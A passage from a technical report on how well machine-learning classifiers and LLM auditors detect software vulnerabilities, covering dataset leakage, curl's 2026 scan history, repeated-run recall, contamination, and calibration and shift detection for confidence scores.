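Copies inflate scores more directly, because a model can memorize their labels in training. Ding and colleagues found that, ignoring spacing, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in the BigVul dataset and 18.9% in CVEfixes were exact copies of training functions. If a model detects 40% of new vulnerabilities and all the copied ones, its measured recall on BigVul would be 0.127 + 0.873 × 0.40, or about 48%. Exact copies alone therefore raise recall only moderately. Near-copies probably raise it more, since developers often fix the same mistake in several functions in a single commit, and a random split puts some of those functions in the training set and others in the test set.

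Random splits also let models train on later code and predict earlier flaws, which no team can do in practice. Training on information that would not be available when the model is used is called data snooping, and Arp and colleagues found it in 57% of the papers they examined.

Classifiers can also miss flaws in long functions, because many process only a fixed number of tokens, 512 in the case of CodeBERT, and standard training programs cut off the rest. If the flaw is in the part that was cut, the training example is labeled "vulnerable" but contains only harmless code, so the model learns nothing useful about the flaw from it. In use, the model cannot detect a flaw beyond the limit. If a fix lies entirely beyond the limit, the model receives the same input for the vulnerable and fixed versions. A team can at least identify these cases by counting tokens, and should not accept a "safe"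 label for a function that the model has processed only in part.

Undiscovered vulnerabilities are harder to deal with because nobody knows which "safe" functions contain them. If 1% of PrimeVul's 228,800 "safe" functions were vulnerable, that would be about 2,300 functions, a quarter of all the vulnerable ones in the dataset. They would affect training in the same way as unflagged code that a team adds to its data as "safe", and a model would get credit for missing any that were in a test set.

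### What better data and larger models can change

Dataset builders can remove copies, split the data by date and correct many of the labels. This makes test scores more realistic, and the results with TitanVul suggest that cleaner labels can also produce better models. But models fine-tuned on PrimeVul still missed about nine in ten vulnerabilities at the 0.5% false-alarm limit, so these repairs are not enough on their own.

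Adding more projects to the training data should weaken shortcuts that work in only one project, such as a naming prefix, but it will not remove shortcuts that work everywhere, such as the tendency of fixes to add code. More data of the same kind also won't help with undiscovered vulnerabilities, because the code that contains them will still be wrongly labeled "safe".

Model size alone has made little difference on the paired tests. Among the classifiers fine-tuned on PrimeVul, a model with 60 million parameters judged 1% of pairs correctly, and those with seven billion judged 2–3% correctly. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests, the best open model, with 27 billion parameters, did as well as the best commercial one. They also cite, but did not reproduce, a system of cooperating agents that judged 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs correctly after first working out how the code was supposed to behave. Changing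 the method may therefore improve accuracy much more than putting a single question to a larger model.

No training method can supply information about callers that the model never receives. Giving the model the whole repository, as many LLM auditors now do, removes that limit. Risse, Liu and Böhme also suggest that a tool output the condition under which a function is vulnerable. For `slice_size`, the condition would be that `num_splits` equals zero, and a developer or another program could then check whether any caller allows it.

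## Do large language models that search for vulnerabilities escape the problem?

Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, an LLM auditor can check a suspected vulnerability by opening other files to see how callers use the function, compiling the program and running tests. No classifier in Chen and colleagues' experiment found more than 22% of the vulnerabilities in unseen projects, but we can't infer from that figure how many an LLM auditor misses.

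### Confirmed discoveries in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, the model ran inside the coding tool Claude Code, in an isolated container, with a one-paragraph prompt. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details, and outsiders could check little of this at the time.

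Outsiders can now check more of it. The table compares the 22 May counts from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* with those on Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. The November column also includes findings by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates outside security firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
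| Candidates those firms judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Findings maintainers fixed | 97 | 629 |

The reports went to 680 open-source projects. The CVE catalogue lists 230 of the findings, including flaws in OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. A model cannot have memorised the label of a flaw that nobody had found before, so these discoveries are better evidence of skill than a score on old CVEs.

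Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks' NOVA system produced 14,090 findings in 3,915 open-source projects. But the company named none of the projects, so outsiders can't confirm the count.

Maintainers' accounts of AI-generated reports changed during 2026. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. In January he ended the project's paid bug bounty because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports, as Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* recounts. By October, in *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) was calling AI-generated reports typically accurate, though much too wordy.

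The share of findings counted as valid depends on who judges them. Outside firms accepted 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by November, including real bugs that a maintainer might decline to fix. That month, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers accepted 5 as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and judged 3 not to be bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Only 11% of the findings met curl's recently raised standards for a vulnerability, but 91% identified a real defect, which is close to the firms' figure.

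These figures measure precision, not recall.

### Why a finding can be proved and an empty result cannot

Suppose an LLM auditor suspects a bug in the unfixed `get_value`, which accepts negative indexes. It can write a short test that calls the function with an index of −5 and run it under a memory checker, which reports a read outside the array. Anyone can repeat the test to confirm the bug without trusting the model.

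If the auditor finds nothing, there is no equivalent test. The auditor returns the same empty list whether it skipped the file, ran out of its budget, followed a prompt that directed it elsewhere, or read the function and misjudged it.

Even when a tool reports a flaw, a test proves only how the program behaves. Someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is a vulnerability, especially when it causes no crash. Only 8% of NOVA's findings are of the types that fuzzers have traditionally caught by feeding a program malformed input until it fails. Many of the others are errors such as missing permission checks, which can't be tested without a rule about who is allowed to do what.

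A member of the OpenSSL project writes in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that the project received just over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, of which 43 led to a CVE. Engineers had to investigate the rest as well, and showing that a flaw could not be exploited often took more work than confirming one that could. Each report concerned one suspected flaw in a known place, but declaring a repository safe would require showing that none of its code can be exploited.

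Checking findings before reporting them spares maintainers false alarms, but it can also discard real flaws, as the alert filters in Xiong and Zhang's tests did. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, checking reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). At Anthropic, human review is the bottleneck, and by November about 28,000 candidate findings had neither gone through outside review nor been sent directly to a maintainer.

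### What came after the empty results for curl

Many people examined curl in 2026, so its history shows how far an empty or nearly empty scan result can be trusted. On 6 May the project received a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from a Mythos scan of its 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). Three of the others were behaviours that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

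| Date in 2026 | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Mythos | 1 vulnerability accepted |
| Next release | Many researchers and tools | 18 vulnerabilities fixed |
| 24 August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | No further findings |
| Following days | AISLE, a security company | 6 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers |
| 24 October | Reports from many researchers | 13 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting release |
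| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 5 vulnerabilities accepted out of 45 |

One of the 18 flaws had been in curl since March 2001, so the code that Mythos scanned must have contained it. As SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* explains, curl's library could reuse an existing connection even after the program using the library had changed its client certificate or private key. The Mythos report had listed connection reuse among the areas it covered, so an auditor's list of the areas it examined does not show that it would have recognised a flaw in them.

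The August results come from Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort founded AISLE and has a commercial interest in the comparison, but he quotes a post in which Stenberg himself wrote that Mythos "can't find any more" and that Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort also claims that AISLE found new flaws in FreeBSD after Mythos had searched it. Two months after the empty results, Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, counted 13 confirmed vulnerabilities.

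These numbers do not measure Mythos's recall. Some of the later flaws may have entered the code after the scan, and many researchers probably spent far more effort finding them than went into the single scan in May. curl is also an unusually hard target, since earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. But the tools that returned nothing in August were among the best available, and more vulnerabilities turned up within days.

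### Running the same search again

Suppose one run finds a particular bug with probability 0.3. If the runs are independent, the probability that five runs all miss it is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 17%. For 15 runs, it is about 0.5%.

Runs of one model are rarely independent in this way, because they share their training, prompt and tools. Suppose the 0.3 is really an average over two kinds of bug. Each run has an even chance of finding six in ten of them and never finds the other four. Five runs then miss a bug with probability

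0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5<sup>5</sup> = 0.42

More runs cannot bring this below 0.4. A single run has the same detection rate in both cases, so a team can't use that rate to predict how much repetition will help.

If a team first thought there was an even chance that a module contained one such bug, five independent runs that find nothing should lower its estimate to 14%, but five runs with the shared blind spot should lower it only to about 30%.

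In *Patch-to-PoC* (February 2026), agents tried to reproduce 100 Linux kernel bugs that developers had already fixed, and repeated runs mostly failed on the same bugs. The first run reproduced 56 bugs and the second reproduced 52. If every bug had had the same 54% chance of being reproduced in each run, about 21 would have been missed both times, but 37 were. A third attempt at those 37 reproduced one, and further attempts reproduced no more.

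Reproducing a known bug is a different task from discovering one, so 64% is not the agents' recall in an open search. But reporting only what an agent can demonstrate would have discarded 36 of these 100 real bugs, even after repeated attempts.

*The History Is the Detector* (September 2026) tested repeated searches of Pillow, a Python library for images. A set of rules picked out 30,594 places in the code. After filtering, an agent running OpenAI's gpt-5-mini judged the remaining candidates. Ten identical runs reported between 125 and 147 findings each. Together they reported 243 different locations, only 56 of which appeared in every run. Almost all the variation came from the model judging the same candidate differently in different runs. On average, three runs found 76% of what the ten found together, and five runs found 86%.

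The findings were far from independent, though. The model reported some locations in almost every run and others only rarely. If all locations had been equally likely to appear in each run, at most about two of the 243 would have appeared in all ten.

Those percentages only compare runs with other runs. The old version of Pillow used in the test contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, and only 5 of them were among the candidates the model judged. More runs could not have found the other 16, so recall could not have exceeded 24%, however consistent the judgements were.

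Other systems vary less between runs. *AgentLens* (November 2026) describes a tool that looks for security flaws in AI agents. In five runs on the coding assistant Aider, with Claude Opus 4.6 generating the tests, the tool found seven or eight validated vulnerabilities each time. All five runs used the same map of the program, which removed one source of variation. The tool may also have found somewhat different flaws in each run, even though the count was steady.

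### How much do they find of what is already known?

To estimate recall, researchers need code with known vulnerabilities. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models on ten small JavaScript applications, five times each. Their answer key was the 44 findings of a rule-based analyser sold by their employer, Snyk. A model got credit for naming the right type of vulnerability, even if it gave the wrong line.

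The models found between 68% and 81% of the reference findings. Tal and colleagues emphasise that these figures measure agreement with Snyk's product, which is not always right. In one application, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's analyser had not reported, and Tal and colleagues think the models were probably correct.

In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that did not exist. The code built what looked like a database query and passed it to a function called `dbQuery`, but that function, which the models could read, only printed the text and returned an empty list. Repeating the scan would not have exposed the error, because it appeared in every run.

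The misses were just as consistent. At its medium setting, Claude Opus 4.6 found the same known vulnerabilities in all five runs, so the four repeat runs added none. At its high setting, it missed every path-traversal flaw in the largest application in every run. These flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Tal and colleagues observed that the models tended to report one example of a repeated mistake without listing the others.

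By contrast, about half of the 161 findings outside the answer key appeared in only one of five runs. Sonnet 4.6 produced many of these, and Opus 4.6 produced few. When a team's list of alerts changes from run to run, much of the change may come from doubtful reports, which the team might mistake for real flaws uncovered by repeated runs.

Average detection rates can also hide whether different prompts miss the same flaws. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a finding counts only if it matches the vulnerability type, web address and parameter in the public demonstration, which is a stricter rule than Tal and colleagues use. The detection rate is the number of detections divided by the number of prompts times the number of plugins tested. If two prompts each find five of ten known flaws, the rate is 50% whether they find the same five and together miss the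 rest, or find different fives and together miss none.

Known CVEs have another weakness as test cases. The model's training data may have included the flaw, its fix and articles about it, so the model can recognise the flaw without analysing the code. This is called contamination, and it makes measured recall higher than recall on undiscovered flaws. Chen and colleagues withheld projects from their classifiers' training, but someone using a finished commercial model cannot do that.

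Researchers can instead test a model on flaws that became public after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Xiong and Zhang did this for part of their test of alert filters. The precaution doesn't last, because a newer model may have trained on the same flaws, and researchers can't apply it with confidence if the developer doesn't publish a cutoff. Flaws found after the cutoff may also be harder than older ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the model had trained on the older ones.

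### What counts as unfamiliar when the training data are secret?

A team that trains its own classifier can compare new code with the training set, but a team using a commercial model has to judge from general knowledge which kinds of code the model has probably seen little of.

Large language models are likely to have this problem with private frameworks. According to Stenberg, AI analysers are useful partly because they have information about how third-party libraries behave and what network protocols require, so they can detect code that uses a library wrongly. A company's internal library has no public documentation. An agent with access to the library's source can read it, but may rely on appearances instead, as the false alarms about `dbQuery` suggest. It could also miss a vulnerability if a private function called `clean_path` doesn't remove dangerous characters.

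Rare programming languages pose a similar problem because fewer public examples show which constructs are dangerous. Code written after the training cutoff is often less of a worry, because most new code uses old languages and repeats old mistakes. The risk is greater if a library has changed what a function guarantees and the model relies on the old guarantee. Stenberg adds that the AI tools have so far reported only familiar kinds of error in curl. They may be unable to recognise other kinds, but people rarely find new kinds of vulnerability either.

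Compiled programs are another case, because compilation removes variable names, types and much of the structure that a reader of source code depends on. In an October 2026 paper on VulDec, Grasso and colleagues used small fine-tuned models to look for vulnerabilities in binaries. One model translated the machine instructions back into C-like code, and a second classified the result. They tested the pair on more than a thousand functions from PHP, OpenJPEG and Poppler, three projects that had supplied no training data.

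| Input to the classifier | Projects | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original source code | Seen in training | 44% |
| Original source code | Unseen | 28% |
| Code reconstructed by the VulDec model | Unseen | 28% |
| Code reconstructed by Ghidra, a rule-based tool | Unseen | 4% |

The unfamiliar projects are the more likely cause of the drop in recall from 44% to 28%. The second and third rows rule out the reconstruction, since the classifier did no better when it received the original source code. In the last row, the code was also unfamiliar in style, because Ghidra's output differs from the human-written code on which the classifier had trained, and recall fell almost to zero. Only about 3% of the test functions were vulnerable, so 28% corresponds to roughly nine detections, and a larger test might give a noticeably different number.

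These results apply to small classifiers that read at most 256 tokens at a time. A large model can run the binary, inspect its memory and try inputs, none of which VulDec's classifier could do. The four-row comparison is still a useful way to test such an agent, because it separates the effect of unfamiliar projects from the effect of an unfamiliar form of code.

The model itself can also change, because a company that offers auditing as an online service can replace it without renaming the service. Stenberg thinks that Anthropic doesn't officially state which model OSS Scanner uses or how often it rescans a project. Tal and colleagues' results show what a replacement could alter.

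| | Claude Opus 4.6, high setting | Claude Opus 4.7, maximum setting |
|---|---|---|
| Overall recall | 68% | 71% |
| Precision | 90% | 70% |
| Recall on cross-site request forgery | 0% | 100% |
| Recall on type-validation errors | 0% | 80% |
| Recall on cross-site scripting | 100% | 70% |

Overall recall rose slightly, but the newer model missed some cross-site scripting flaws, a type the older model had always found. The settings differed as well as the models, and some vulnerability types had very few examples. Even so, a team that had tested the older model and stopped checking for cross-site scripting by hand would be relying on a result that no longer held for the newer one.

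### Are the worries about classifiers obsolete?

Large language models largely escape the problem when their findings come with a working test. A maintainer who can reproduce a flaw doesn't need to know whether the model's training data contained similar code. An agent that reads a function's callers also avoids the limit that made the verdict on `slice_size` unreliable when it was judged in isolation. Stenberg considers AI analysers significantly better at finding security flaws than any earlier code analysers, although he dismissed much of the excitement about Mythos as marketing. He warns that projects that don't use them leave flaws for attackers to find.

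None of this helps with code where the agent reports nothing. Teams rarely know an agent's recall on their own code, and its impressive discoveries may make them more willing to drop the other checks that would catch what it misses. The classifiers' weak results at least gave people a reason to keep those checks.

A better argument for giving some weight to an empty result is that attackers use the same models. In May 2026, Linux founder Linus Torvalds said that the kernel's private security list had become nearly unmanageable because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs. If different people find the same flaws, a project that scans its code and fixes what it finds removes many of the flaws an attacker with similar tools would discover. This reduces the risk even if many vulnerabilities remain.

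The protection is weaker against an attacker who uses a different system or searches one target for much longer. AISLE's system, for example, found new problems in curl only days after two leading tools had found nothing more. The curl project uses AI reviewers alongside human review, conventional analysers and fuzzing. Stenberg wants further scans with several AI tools until they stop finding new problems.

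## Does a model's own confidence show when it is likely to be wrong?

A team that can't check every "safe" label might check only those the model is unsure about. The classifier gave the unfixed `get_value` a score of 0.41, so its confidence in the "safe" label is 0.59. If the team rereads every function labelled safe with a confidence below 0.7, someone will see the missing check. But the team won't reread a vulnerable function that the model labels safe with a confidence of 0.95, so it will miss the vulnerability.

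### How unfamiliar code can get a confident label

In its last step, a classifier computes one number for each label and converts the two numbers into probabilities. If z<sub>v</sub> is the number for "vulnerable" and z<sub>s</sub> the number for "safe", then

P(vulnerable) = e<sup>z<sub>v</sub></sup> / (e<sup>z<sub>v</sub></sup> + e<sup>z<sub>s</sub></sup>)

For the function `get_value`, the classifier's two raw scores might be 0.40 and 0.76, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.41 and 0.59. The model's confidence is the larger probability, 0.59. The two probabilities always add up to 1, because the classifier has no third output for code unlike anything in its training data.

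Suppose a classifier has learned from security fixes, which usually add checks, that functions with more `if` statements are safer. Its log-odds that a function is vulnerable, z<sub>v</sub> − z<sub>s</sub>, start at 1 and fall by 1 with each `if`. No training function has more than four, so the log-odds in training never fall below −3, where the classifier's confidence in a "safe" label is 95%. A function in a new project with ten `if` statements has log-odds of −9, so the classifier labels it safe with 99.99% confidence, even if none of the ten checks the index that an attacker controls.

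Real classifiers combine many more features in more complicated ways, but they can fail similarly. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) warn that a code model may label a vulnerable function safe with high confidence because the function resembles harmless code in its training data.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into M groups, or bins, by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels:

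ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (|B<sub>m</sub>| / n) × |acc(B<sub>m</sub>) − conf(B<sub>m</sub>)|

Here |B<sub>m</sub>| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of correct labels and conf is the average confidence. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 predictions.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
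| 500 | 95% | 80% | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points |
| 300 | 80% | 70% | 0.3 × 10 = 3 points |
| 200 | 60% | 55% | 0.2 × 5 = 1 point |

The ECE is 11.5%, and the model is overconfident in every bin.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still miss vulnerabilities. For example, if 1% of functions are vulnerable, a program that labels every function safe with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated but misses every vulnerability.

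### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a team accepts a model's label only if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and sends the rest of the code to another check. The share of labels the team accepts is called coverage. This works only if wrong labels score lower than correct ones, which is a different requirement from calibration. The five invented functions below show the difference.

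| Function | Confidence in the label | Confidence minus 0.25 | Label correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.72 | Yes |
| B | 0.95 | 0.70 | No |
| C | 0.90 | 0.65 | Yes |
| D | 0.85 | 0.60 | Yes |
| E | 0.75 | 0.50 | No |

If the team accepts all five labels, 60% are correct. If it rejects the least confident one, E, 75% of the rest are correct. Rejecting D as well lowers the figure to 67%, and rejecting C lowers it to 50%, because the confident mistake on B makes up a growing share of the remaining labels. An accuracy-rejection curve plots these percentages against the share of labels rejected. The area under the curve summarises how well the score ranks correct labels above wrong ones.

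The area under the accuracy-coverage curve also depends on the model's accuracy. If a model labels a fraction a of the functions correctly and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the curve is flat on average and the area is a. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the other extreme, a perfect ranking, in which every correct label has higher confidence than every incorrect one. All accepted labels are then correct until coverage exceeds a, after which accuracy at coverage c is a/c, so the area is a(1 − ln a).

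### Thirteen signals for seven code models

To test how well confidence scores work for code, Rathnasuriya and Yang fine-tuned seven models, including CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and Qwen2.5-Coder, on the Devign dataset and evaluated them on 2,732 withheld functions. Accuracy was between 59.6% and 64.3%. The four largest models found only 40–55% of the vulnerable functions, so there were many misses to identify using confidence scores.

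The researchers compared thirteen signals of uncertainty. Six are calculated from the model's output probabilities for a single prediction. These include the higher of the two probabilities, the gap between them, and entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Most of the other signals measure disagreement, either between repeated predictions with parts of the network randomly switched off or between separately trained copies of the model.

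Before any correction, the ECE ranged from 1.79% to 48.65%, depending on the model and the signal. Some of the largest errors are weak evidence of overconfidence because they come from entropy. For that signal, the researchers used 1 minus the entropy as the confidence, which isn't designed to match the share of correct labels.

The researchers then recalibrated the scores with three standard methods, which adjust a score using predictions whose correctness is known. Temperature scaling divides the score by a constant. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, and isotonic regression fits a stepped curve that never falls. They fitted each method on validation data and measured the result on the test functions.

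Platt scaling and isotonic regression usually reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) sharply. Temperature scaling was less reliable and raised the ECE of CodeBERT's ordinary confidence score from 14.6% to 20.3%. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of CodeBERT's entropy score from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the area under its accuracy-rejection curve stayed near 0.754. The recalibrated score was a much better estimate of how often the model was right, but it was no better at identifying which labels were wrong.

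CodeBERT labeled 63.3% of the functions correctly, so ranking its labels at random would give an area of about 0.63, and a perfect ranking would give about 0.92. Its confidence scores gave 0.754, about two fifths of the way from random to perfect. A team could use the scores to choose what to review first, but many wrong labels would still have higher confidence than correct ones.

Several of CodeBERT's other signals also had areas near 0.754, although their ECEs ranged from 12% to over 35%. With only two labels, the six signals based on a single prediction depend only on the higher of the two probabilities, so they must rank the functions in the same order. The study's thirteen signals therefore produced fewer than thirteen different rankings.

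### Why recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged

Suppose a recalibration f is strictly increasing, so a higher score always stays higher:

s<sub>i</sub> > s<sub>j</sub> if and only if f(s<sub>i</sub>) > f(s<sub>j</sub>).

The same k functions therefore have the k highest scores before and after, so the team accepts the same labels at any fixed coverage.

In the table of five functions, subtracting 0.25 from each score lowers the average confidence from 0.88 to 0.63, close to the accuracy of 0.60. A team that accepts the three most confident labels still accepts A, B and C, including the wrong label on B. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the team would accept three labels before recalibration and none after it, but raising the threshold on the original scores would have the same effect.

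Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, because it can map several different scores to the same value. Fitted to these five functions, it gives A a score of 1, B, C and D a score of 0.67 each, and E a score of 0. A team that wants to accept three labels then has to choose two of B, C and D arbitrarily. The proof therefore does not fully cover the CodeBERT result above, since isotonic regression can create ties even though it never reverses the order of two scores.

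Rathnasuriya and Yang also tested the models on defect prediction, which means predicting whether a program will work, give wrong output, run too long or crash. For one disagreement signal, isotonic regression cut CodeBERT's ECE from 72.13% to 0.10%. But across the seven models, the recalibrated signal had areas of only 0.77–0.84, roughly what random rankings would give for models that were 76–85% accurate. A score can have an ECE near zero if it gives almost every prediction the same value, the model's average accuracy.

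A score needs new information to improve the ranking. In experiments on images, Rabanser and Papernot got the largest improvements by averaging several separately trained models. The code study included such ensembles among its signals, but the highest area it reports for vulnerability detection is 0.754.

The study is limited by its dataset, Devign, which is old, comes from two projects, and has many wrong labels. Some of the models' confident "errors" may therefore have been right. The test set is nearly balanced, unlike ordinary code, and an accuracy-rejection curve counts false alarms and misses equally. Most importantly for unfamiliar code, the researchers did not test the models under distribution shift.

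### Confidence under distribution shift

In the most direct evidence on code, Ievtushenko and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy fell from 0.680 to 0.539 on code less like its training data, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78.

When only the base rate changes, a team can correct the scores with a formula. In a worked example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast decision models, such a change raised the ECE from 0.01 to 0.15 but reduced accuracy only modestly. If b is the base rate in the training data and b′ the new one, the correction is

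new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[b′ / (1 − b′)] − ln[b / (1 − b)]

This is the earlier Bayes' theorem correction written in log-odds, and the team has to know the new base rate to use it. It shifts every function's log-odds by the same amount, so the ranking of functions by P(vulnerable) stays the same.

Recalibration on familiar data may not help with other shifts. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers fitted temperature scaling to clear satellite images and tested it on very cloudy ones. One model's ECE was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recalibration can raise image models' ECE under severe shifts.

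Shift can also make the confidence ranking less reliable. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted pictures and on tissue samples from a different hospital system. The larger the shift, the further the models fell below the ideal curve, so rejecting uncertain predictions became less effective at removing errors. These experiments did not involve code, but the example with ten `if` statements shows how a vulnerability classifier could have the same problem.

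A team can recalibrate the model on the new code if it has some correct labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a finding that 50 labelled examples can restore most of the lost calibration. Vulnerability detection will usually need more, because if 1% of functions are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 has about a 61% chance of containing no vulnerable functions.

### Confidence stated in words

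An LLM auditor that answers in text does not automatically give a probability for its verdict. Some services report the probability of each word the model produces, but this measures how likely the wording is, and a wrong verdict can be worded very predictably. Users can also ask the model how confident it is.

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write code and then estimate the probability that it was secure. They checked the code with functional tests and attacks. On short, self-contained Python tasks, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.41, depending on the model, although the study also reports a range of 0.25 to 0.46. When the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in whole repositories, ECE rose to 0.70–0.73. The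 share of all outputs that were insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 0.8 rose from 9–17% to 70–83%.

These models are older, and they were judging code they had just written, not looking for flaws in existing code. Code that failed its functional tests also counted as insecure, so some of the errors involved broken programs. Even so, their stated confidence fell far too little when the task became much harder.

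Newer models can also be confidently wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-6 Luna had to choose the correct legal holding from a list or abstain if none was correct. When none was correct, it still chose a holding in 60% of cases, with an average stated confidence of 0.91.

A model's stated confidence sometimes barely varies. *RuleForge* (2026), which presents a system that writes rules for detecting web vulnerabilities, asked the model to rate each rule it wrote. The ratings all lay between 0.7 and 0.9 and did not usefully separate good rules from bad ones. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave a confidence of 1.000 for every support ticket, although it classified only 46% correctly. Recalibrating the scores with isotonic regression changed them all to 0.480, which is close to the true accuracy, but identical scores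 don't help decide which tickets to check.

According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), stated confidence on general questions can still rank answers usefully, although models often fail to abstain when their confidence is low. In the legal test, rejecting answers with stated confidence below 0.90 removed many of GPT-6 Luna's wrong choices, but finding a threshold that works requires labelled data.

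Agreement between models can also help separate correct from wrong answers. In the study of support tickets, agreement among eight language models did so with an AUROC of 0.59–0.77. But different models can make the same mistakes, as can repeated runs of one model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Ranking code for review and discarding it

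A team can use a confidence score to decide what to review first, provided its other checks stay in place. In the earlier example of 100,000 functions, a classifier with a recall of 0.30 labelled 94,875 functions safe, and 350 of them were vulnerable. Careful reviewers who read a random tenth of these functions would find about 35 of the vulnerabilities. If the tenth labelled with the least confidence contained vulnerabilities at twice the average rate, reviewers who read that tenth instead would find about 70. On unfamiliar code, the missed vulnerabilities could be concentrated among the most confident labels, so the team should also spend part of its reviewing time on randomly chosen functions.

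Discarding every finding scored below a threshold is riskier. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a security scanner that suppresses findings with scores under 0.30 as likely false alarms. Its reported recall of 100% was measured on artificial test cases, so it doesn't indicate how many real flaws the rule would hide in another team's code.

Even when scores are well calibrated, a large discarded pile can contain many vulnerabilities. Suppose the team discards 90,000 of the 100,000 functions, and the discarded functions have an average score of 0.2%. If the scores are calibrated on this code, the expected number of vulnerabilities in the pile is the sum of the scores, 180, more than a third of the 500 in the codebase. If the scores are too low because the code is unfamiliar, the expected number is higher, and the team could not tell from the scores alone.

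Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend that a team first decide how much risk it will accept among the labels it no longer checks. In vulnerability detection, the important risk is that a vulnerable function is labelled safe. The team then uses labelled validation data to find the threshold that accepts the most labels within its risk limit, and tests that threshold on separate data without changing it.

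The team needs labelled examples from its own code, including enough real vulnerabilities, to learn whether a threshold is safe there. Even if the threshold discards none of 20 randomly chosen known vulnerabilities, it could still discard up to about 14% of similar ones (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

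## How can a shift be detected before anyone knows the right answers?

A team may not learn for years that a "safe" label was wrong, because someone has to read the code or discover the flaw some other way. But the team has the new code and the classifier's scores immediately, and can compare them with the code and scores from when it measured the classifier's recall. If they differ a lot, the measured recall may no longer apply.

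### Comparing new code with a reference set

The simplest tests compare one number per function, such as its length or its score. The team collects this number for a reference set, usually the functions from its held-out test, and for a batch of new functions. In this invented example, the classifier gives the new functions higher scores overall:

| Score | Reference set | New functions |
|---|---|---|
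| Up to 0.2 | 70% | 55% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.5 | 25% | 35% |
| Above 0.5 | 5% | 10% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting shifts, writes it as

Z = sup<sub>z</sub> |F<sub>p</sub>(z) − F<sub>q</sub>(z)|

F<sub>p</sub>(z) is the share of reference functions with a score of z or less, and F<sub>q</sub>(z) is the same share for the new functions. In the example, the two shares differ by 15 percentage points at a score of 0.2 and by 5 points at 0.5. If they differ by no more than 15 points at every other score, Z is 0.15.

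The population stability index (PSI) adds up the differences between the bands:

PSI = Σ<sub>i</sub> (q<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>) × ln(q<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>)

For the table, this gives about 0.10. Teams usually compare the PSI with a fixed threshold, often 0.1 or 0.25.

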